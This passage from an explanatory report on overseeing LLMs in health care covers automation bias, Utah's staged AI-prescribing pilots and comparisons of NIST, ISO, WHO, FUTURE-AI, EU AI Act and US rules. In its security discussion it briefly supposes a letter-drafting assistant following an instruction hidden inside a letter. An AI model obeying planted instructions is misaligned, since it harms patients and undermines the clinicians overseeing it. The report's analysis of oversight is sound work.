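The LAAF review proposes the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, as one indicator for this kind of oversight. It is easy to collect but hard to interpret, since a low rate could mean an excellent model or inattentive reviewers. A hospital could learn more by occasionally putting a draft with a known error into the queue and counting how often doctors find it, using software to stop the draft from leaving the hospital. If doctors found 70 of 100 planted errors, the true detection rate would probably lie between about 60% and 79%. The doctors should know that the hospital does this, and the hospital should use the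 results to change workloads before anyone uses them to discipline a doctor.

If a hospital provides none of these conditions, the reviewer mainly serves to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

### Utah's staged oversight

Reviewing every output in full takes time that the AI was supposed to save, so some regulators allow less review as evidence accumulates. In October 2026 Nolla Health announced a pilot in Utah in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults answer a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone, and the process takes 10 to 15 minutes. The stages below come from the company's description in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

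| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | Not given |

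To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. These are proper acceptance criteria set in advance, which most of the proposals described so far lack.

They are fairly weak statistical evidence. If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 500 patients, it could be as high as about 0.6%. This is probably acceptable for acne, where serious harm is unlikely to begin with, but it would not be for blood thinners.

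Another problem with the agreement target is that automation bias will raise the agreement rate if physicians see the AI's prescription before deciding what they would prescribe. They could avoid this by writing their own prescription first, at least for a sample of patients.

The monthly sample in stage 3 is better at finding common errors than rare ones. If 10 of 1,000 prescriptions in a month were harmful, a 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time. A physician must also review every reported side effect, which should catch some of the harmful prescriptions the sample misses, but only after the patient has been harmed and reported it.

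This approach proved controversial in an earlier Utah pilot, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions. The pilot has similar stages and excludes controlled substances. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend it immediately. The state refused, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal in advance. It added that it receives monthly reports and can change or cancel the pilot if the company misses safety benchmarks.

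That answers the concern about the first stage but not about the later ones, which the board seems to have feared most. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the advocacy group Public Citizen, warns of designs in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". But the incidents reported in the Doctronic pilot ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Physicians could stop a bad renewal during the period these results cover, so the results indicate how often and how seriously the AI disagrees with physicians, but not how well sampling would work without that protection.

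### When the model checks the clinician

A hospital can also reverse the roles and have the clinician do the work while the model looks for mistakes. If the model misses a mistake, the patient is no worse off than without the model, provided the clinician hasn't become less careful because the model is checking.

OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, reported a study of this arrangement in 2025. An LLM read the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician decided how to respond. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study did not show a significant improvement in patient outcomes, and the model's developer helped to run it, so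 independent trials would be valuable.

Automation bias can persist even when doctors answer before they see the AI's advice. Doctors in the CORA experiment worked in this order and still gave up 23 correct answers. The order may matter less than expected. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

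The main disadvantage is that the clinician saves little time. For discharge letters, a hospital could combine the two arrangements. The assistant would draft the account of the patient's stay, the doctor would enter the allergies and medicines herself, and software would check her entries against the record.

### Reliance after adoption

In *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Yang and Xu (2026) argue that the main ethical risk comes after relying on an LLM has become routine. Hospitals usually test their reviewers earlier, when the system is new and the reviewers are still suspicious of it. Yang and Xu call the study of the later period "adoption-phase ethics". Because expectations and habits change during use, they think prior approval isn't enough and safety can't depend on each clinician's vigilance. They want hospitals to record what the LLM wrote and what clinicians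 changed, give people a clear way to report doubtful outputs, and audit how staff use the system.

Yang and Xu present no data, but an experiment with mammograms supports part of their argument. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers.

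The suggestions did not come from an LLM, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than a hospital should accept. The experiment also had no group that saw errors from the start, so it can't show how much of the fall the ten correct suggestions caused. But it does show that experienced specialists can follow wrong advice from a system that has just performed perfectly.

Less careful review could therefore cancel some or all of an improvement in the model. In the invented example, suppose an update halves the error rate from 2% to 1%, or 100 errors in 10,000 documents. If the reviewers relax and their catch rate falls from 70% to 40%, 60 errors still get through, as many as before. The hospital's tests would show a better model, but its patients would not benefit. The hospital should repeat the planted-error test every few months and compare the results with those from the first weeks.

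Routine use also makes a system harder to switch off. If the hospital has reassigned the hours that doctors once spent writing letters, the person with authority to stop the assistant may hesitate, because stopping it would leave patients waiting days for their letters. The hospital could plan for this by running a ward without the assistant for a day or two each year and checking that the letters still go out.

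## How do the proposals compare with general frameworks and the law?

Most of the proposals above deal with one task or profession. Governments, standards bodies and health experts have also published general frameworks, and a hospital may have to follow several of them at once. These frameworks include most of the requirements that the researchers propose. They differ in what they assess and in what happens to an organisation that ignores them.

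### Six frameworks

| Framework | Author | Purpose | What it assesses | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) | An expert group appointed by the European Commission | Turn four principles into seven requirements | An AI system | Voluntary |
| AI Risk Management Framework (2023) and its generative AI profile (2024) | NIST, a US standards agency | Help organisations find, measure and reduce risks | How an organisation handles the risks of its AI | Voluntary |
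| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Two international standards bodies | Set up a management system for AI | An organisation | Voluntary, but auditors can certify compliance |
| Six principles (2021) and guidance on large multimodal models (2024) | The World Health Organization (WHO) | Guide governments, developers and health services | Health AI and the institutions that use it | Voluntary |
| FUTURE-AI (2025) | 117 experts from 50 countries | Make medical AI trustworthy enough to deploy | A medical AI tool, from design to monitoring | Voluntary |
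| AI Act (2024, amended 2026) | The European Union | Protect health, safety and rights while supporting the EU market | An AI system with a stated purpose | Binding |

NIST divides risk management into four functions. An organisation assigns responsibility for AI risks (govern), works out whom a system could harm (map), tests it (measure) and acts on the results (manage). The generative AI profile applies these functions to 12 risks, including hallucination, which NIST calls confabulation. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. A hospital following the profile would test how often its discharge assistant omits an allergy, but it would have to set its own limit, such as 1 in 1,000.

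ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign roles, assess risks, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. Certification covers how the organisation manages AI, not the quality of its products. A certified company could still sell an assistant that leaves out allergies, although it should have a procedure for detecting such errors.

The WHO's six principles cover autonomy, safety, transparency, accountability, equity and sustainability. Its later guidance deals with large multimodal models, which accept images and other inputs as well as text. Elnaeem (2026) notes in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, that this guidance warns against automation bias and against handing clinical judgement to a model without supervision.

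FUTURE-AI is probably the most practical of the voluntary frameworks for a medical team. Its name stands for fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Universality means that a tool works outside the place where its developers built it. The framework turns the six principles into 30 practices, such as testing a tool on data from other hospitals, and sets higher standards for tools that are ready for patients than for prototypes. It covers medical AI in general and is not specific to LLMs.

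The next table gives a rough judgement of how specific the voluntary frameworks are compared with the researchers' proposals. "Value" means that a source mainly explains why something matters. "Process" means that it calls for a procedure or record, "test" means that it calls for a particular kind of evaluation, and "number" means that at least one proposal sets a threshold.

| Requirement | Researchers' proposals | EU expert group | NIST | ISO/IEC 42001 | WHO | FUTURE-AI |
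|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | Number | Process | Test | Process | Process | Test |
| Fairness | Number | Process | Test | Process | Process | Test |
| Privacy | Process | Process | Test | Process | Process | Process |
| Transparency | Process | Process | Process | Process | Process | Test |
| Accountability | Process | Process | Process | Process | Process | Process |
| Human oversight | Process | Process | Process | Process | Process | Process |
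| Security | Value | Process | Test | Process | Value | Process |
| Environmental cost | Value | Process | Test | Process | Value | Value |
| Management system | Rarely covered | Value | Process | Process | Value | Value |

Only the researchers' proposals set numerical limits. This is partly because a general framework has to cover every use, and an error limit that suits a medication list would be unreasonable for a tool that suggests slide titles.

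### What the domain proposals add

A general framework may call for human oversight in an ultrasound department, while Elnaeem specifies what the sonographer should check. Before a software measurement enters the report, the sonographer should confirm that the measuring marks sit on the right anatomy, that the software used the right phase of the heartbeat or the right view of the fetus, and that the value is plausible. If the placement looks doubtful, the sonographer should measure again by hand. The department should also recheck how the software measures after each new version.

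Elnaeem labels every recommendation by its basis: a rule or professional standard, a consensus framework, evidence from ultrasound, evidence borrowed from another field, or the author's judgement. More guidelines should do this, because hospitals could then tell which recommendations to test locally. But Elnaeem chose the 43 sources without a second reviewer, so another author might have produced a somewhat different list.

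The domain proposals also contain professional duties that a general framework has little reason to mention. The American Bar Association's committee, for example, covers client consent and what a lawyer may bill for time spent on an AI tool. Other proposals specify when a system should send someone to a human, which a general principle of "human oversight" does not. For example, a health chatbot should show a crisis line to a suicidal user before asking her to agree to anything, and a triage tool needs a limit on missed emergencies.

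### What they leave out

Researchers who propose requirements for one task tend to assume that somebody will keep applying them. The hospital has to repeat the allergy test described earlier whenever the provider changes the model. If the chief pharmacist responsible for it leaves, a management system like the one ISO/IEC 42001 describes should ensure that someone else takes over. Without such a system, the model may be updated twice before the hospital notices that nobody is running the test.

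Security also gets too little attention in the domain proposals, but the AI Act's security rules name attacks on training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. An assistant might pass every accuracy test on ordinary letters and still follow an instruction hidden in a letter.

Most general frameworks include environmental impact, but medical research seldom discusses it. In *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues (2025) examined 673 publications on hospital AI against the WHO's six principles. Only 39 (6%) discussed the principle of responsiveness and sustainability in depth, including one of the 60 on generative AI.

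A hospital could combine the two kinds of source fairly easily, taking its thresholds and referral rules from the domain proposals and its audit procedure and security tests from the general frameworks. Elnaeem's recommendations already build on FUTURE-AI and the WHO's guidance.

### Do the frameworks really agree?

The same word, such as "transparency", can stand for quite different demands in different frameworks, so they may agree less than their many shared terms suggest.

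Under the WHO's transparency principle, developers and health services should publish enough information before design or deployment for the public to debate how a system should work and whether to use it at all. Article 13 of the AI Act, on transparency, instead requires the provider to give the deployer instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups.

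Suppose a provider sells a hospital an emergency triage tool with excellent instructions, and neither tells the public about it. They could comply with Article 13 but would fail the WHO's requirement. If the hospital instead held public meetings for a year and then bought a tool with no accuracy figures, it would do well on the WHO's requirement while the provider broke Article 13. A good hospital would meet both requirements, but a company that meets one framework's "transparency" requirement can't assume it has met another's.

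Shared headings are therefore weak evidence that two documents require the same conduct. It is more useful to compare who must tell whom what, and when.

### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

Articles 8 to 15 contain the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces these articles as amended in 2026. The table uses invented examples to apply them to a tool that ranks emergency patients, a use the Act lists as high-risk.

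| Duty | Example for the triage tool | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The provider looks for ways the tool could underrate an emergency, reduces them and tests the result | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Data (Article 10) | The test records resemble the hospital's patients, and the provider checks for bias | Which definition of fairness to use |
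| Technical documentation (Article 11) | A file shows how the tool meets each requirement | Little, since an annex lists the contents |
| Records (Article 12) | The tool automatically logs events needed to trace problems | Exactly which events to log |
| Information (Article 13) | The instructions warn that the tool is less reliable for asthma | What patients learn |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | A nurse can understand, overrule and stop the tool | What share of errors she must catch |
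| Accuracy and security (Article 15) | The provider declares the tool's accuracy and protects it from manipulation | What accuracy is appropriate |

Article 9 comes close to requiring what this reference calls an acceptance criterion. The provider must test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A provider that picks a threshold after seeing the results would break the law once the duty applies. But the Act doesn't set the threshold, so two providers of similar triage tools could choose very different ones, though technical standards may narrow the range.

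Experiments on automation bias make the Act's oversight rules look weaker. A system must enable the people overseeing it to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely on it too much, but the trial with AI-trained physicians suggests that awareness is not enough. The Act also requires a design that people can oversee effectively. It doesn't expressly require providers to measure how many errors reviewers catch, but a regulator could reasonably ask for that measurement as proof of effective oversight.

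The deployer has its own duties, which appear in full on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A hospital using the triage tool must:

- follow the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative
- monitor the tool, and suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a serious risk
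- report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to others, including the authorities
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell patients that it uses the tool to help make decisions about them

The list doesn't mention time, although "support" could include it. A hospital that gives a nurse ten seconds per patient has arguably not supported her. Six months is a short minimum for keeping logs, because a patient may learn only after that that a bad ranking harmed her. The Act allows for this by requiring a period that suits the system's purpose, so a hospital would do well to keep the logs for as long as a patient can sue.

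Patients can complain to the national authority and, for most of the listed uses, ask for an explanation of a resulting decision, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. For most of the duties, a breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### When the product depends on another company's model

The company that builds a triage tool has often not trained the LLM inside it, so it may be unable to check the LLM's training data or learn about updates in advance. The 2026 amendments address part of this problem. The provider of the high-risk system and the company that supplies the model must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply, and either can now be fined for failing to do so. This duty does not apply to free and open-source components, unless they are general-purpose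 models.

Another amendment applies when a hospital turns a general chatbot into a triage tool and so takes on a provider's obligations. The chatbot's original provider must give the hospital technical documentation, tell it about known failures and let it test the system. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, and many providers of general chatbots will probably do so. The hospital would then have to meet all of a provider's obligations with little of the information it needs, which is a good reason not to repurpose a general chatbot.

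The amendments also make it easier to compare error rates by ethnicity. A hospital needs sensitive patient data to do this, and data protection law restricts the use of such data. The Act now lets deployers, as well as providers, process it to detect and correct serious bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data, such as artificial records, would not work. They must also protect the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. The new rule doesn't require deployers to do this testing.

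### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The dates below match the official text on EUR-Lex.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Rules on telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated output by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses, such as emergency triage and help for judges |
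| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Some 2026 papers, including the LAAF review by Chaturvedi and colleagues, still give August 2026 as the date when the high-risk duties begin. That date was correct when the review's literature search ended in March, but lawmakers signed the change on 8 July and it took effect on 27 July. Anyone planning from an older paper should check the date against the amended law.

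The delay did not affect the disclosure rules in Article 50, as the law firm Cobalt points out. A health chatbot in the EU must already make clear that it is a machine, unless this is obvious. A patient who reads a discharge letter isn't interacting with the software that drafted it, so this rule probably doesn't entitle her to know that software was used. The duty to inform people about high-risk systems would cover her only if the software falls under one of the listed uses. The hospital should tell her anyway, for the reasons given earlier.

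A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch products in November 2027, just before the deadline. How much the exemption matters for LLM products depends on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. It should, because a new model can behave differently on every case, but regulators or courts may have to decide.

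### The link to medical-device law

In the EU, a medical device that contains AI has to satisfy both medical-device law and the AI Act. Medical-device law requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and performs as claimed, and an outside body checks this for all but the lowest-risk devices. The AI Act adds requirements to address problems typical of AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency.

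Lawmakers have tried to avoid making companies do the same work twice. A provider can use a single technical file and combine the AI risk assessment with the one that device law already requires. The outside body that assesses the device also checks whether it meets the AI requirements. Bodies already approved under device law can do this for now if they have shown the necessary competence, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

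The overlap between the AI Act and product law may shrink further. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where product law already protects people at least as well as the Act does, and it can then limit the Act's duties for those products. Machinery has moved almost entirely to its own product law, but medical devices have not, so a provider of a diagnostic LLM should still plan for both sets of rules.

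The high-risk duties may not apply to the discharge assistant if it isn't a medical device. If it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, the duties would begin in August 2028. A triage tool can be both a medical device and a listed use, in which case it would follow the assessment procedure for devices, but the duties would probably begin earlier, in December 2027.

### Rules in the United States

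The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its list of authorised devices that use AI had more than 1,400 entries by the end of 2025, according to Elnaeem. Many of these devices analyse images and aren't LLMs.

Elnaeem discusses a device that guides people through a heart ultrasound, which shows how narrow an authorisation can be. In the main study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients, and experts found the images good enough to judge the size and function of the left ventricle in 98.8% of cases. For the size of a major vein, the figure was only 57.5%, so the first result doesn't justify trusting the device for every assessment. The study also didn't measure whether patients got a correct diagnosis.

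US law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. Roughly, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must advise health professionals rather than patients, and the professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation. An assistant that suggests a lower dose for a patient with failing kidneys might be exempt in the US if it shows the doctor the reasons for its suggestion. In the EU, the same function would very likely make it a high-risk medical device.

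The American exemption depends on what a doctor can review, not on what she does review, so automation bias could undermine it.

The FDA can also agree in advance to certain changes to a device, so that the company can update it without a new application each time. This is sensible for software that improves quickly, but the device can then behave differently from one version to the next. Elnaeem's advice to recheck the software after updates therefore applies to authorised products too.

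State laws add duties. Since January 2025, California has required health providers to include a notice and instructions for reaching a human in AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information. The rule doesn't apply if a licensed professional has reviewed the message. Since January 2026, Texas has required health providers to tell patients about AI used in their care. Illinois has banned AI from providing therapy since August 2025, although therapists may use it for administrative work.

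An AI-generated discharge letter that a doctor has reviewed needs no notice under the California rule, but a Texas hospital would probably have to tell the patient that AI was used. California treats human review as a substitute for disclosure, which protects patients only if the reviewer actually checks the letter.

For legal services, states rely mainly on older rules that reserve the practice of law for licensed lawyers and make them answerable for their work. Consumer law adds some protection. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, a company that had advertised a "robot lawyer". The company had to pay $193,000 and may no longer claim without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer. The order doesn't set a minimum level of accuracy.

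### Are the EU's duties excessive?

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the Act for overregulation and for demanding too much of high-risk systems. On this view, the 2026 amendments were mostly cosmetic because they postponed the duties without fixing them.

Parts of the Act support this criticism. The Act requires training and test data to be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". That standard is hard to interpret for an LLM trained on a large share of the internet, especially for a company that only rents the model. The Act also requires measures against bias, but few of the studies that Huang and colleagues reviewed properly evaluated the remedies they proposed. A small company could spend a lot on measures that don't work, and patients could wait longer for a tool that would have helped them.

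In explaining the delay, the EU concedes that the burden of compliance has been "heavier than expected", but it blames late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. These are good reasons to postpone the duties, but they support the critics less than they may seem to, because they don't show that the duties would be excessive once companies have the standards.

A careful hospital would want many of these duties met anyway. If two pharmacists each spent four minutes per draft checking 3,000 drafts for missing allergies, the test would take about 400 hours of their time in total, which is a lot for one hospital. If the provider runs the test once and sells the assistant to 100 hospitals, that comes to four hours per hospital, and each hospital would need only a smaller local check. So there is a good case for making the provider responsible for most of the testing,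 as the Act does.

Duties that produce documents without changing the product seem hardest to justify. If a company already has a risk file for its medical device, a second file on the same risks won't protect anyone. The Commission's coming decision on overlapping requirements could remove much of this duplication. Using it to drop the tests too would be a mistake, unless device law requires equivalent ones.

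### Would voluntary principles be enough?

The evidence on voluntary principles isn't encouraging. Ihaddouchen and colleagues found that publications on hospital AI discussed an average of 2.0 of the WHO's six principles in depth both before and after the WHO published them in 2021. Only 44 of the 673 publications developed a particular clinical application, and those rarely turned principles into practical measures. Three of the 44 (7%) discussed accountability in depth, compared with 29% of publications overall.

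These figures describe what researchers write, which may differ from what hospitals do. The search ended in December 2023, so the figures are weak evidence about current LLM products. A good discussion of two principles may also be more useful than a mention of all six. Even so, the unchanged average is evidence that publishing good principles does not quickly change how people work.

Voluntary frameworks can still have practical and legal consequences. A hospital can refuse to buy from a company without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or write FUTURE-AI's practices into a contract. A court may ask whether a careful provider would have followed a well-known framework. Voluntary frameworks are also easier to revise than laws. NIST published its generative AI profile about 18 months after its main framework, whereas the EU agreed on the AI Act in 2024 and had to postpone the Act's central duties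 in 2026.

Contracts protect people only if someone with bargaining power insists on them, such as a large hospital that demands test results. A person who asks a chatbot about chest pain can't do that. Companies also have a commercial incentive to skip voluntary measures that their competitors skip. A binding rule removes that incentive, at least among companies that expect regulators to enforce it.

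The EU's duties haven't started, so nobody can yet measure whether they reduce harm. After December 2027, researchers could compare severe errors in similar products before and after the duties apply, although the exemption for older systems will make this harder.

The law could reasonably make a few duties binding and leave the testing methods to voluntary standards. It should require providers to set thresholds before testing, publish the results, keep records and report serious incidents. Voluntary compliance would probably not be enough for these duties, because a company with bad results has the strongest reason to hide them. The standards could explain how to run each test, and experts could update them as models change.

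Even this would leave gaps if the law applied only to systems that the EU classes as high-risk. A law firm's AI research assistant, for example, falls outside that class. The firm must still help its staff learn about AI, but the 2026 amendments make clear that it need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Its clients depend mostly on lawyers' professional duties and on what the firm demands from its supplier. A short voluntary standard with published error rates might help these clients more than another general statement of principles.
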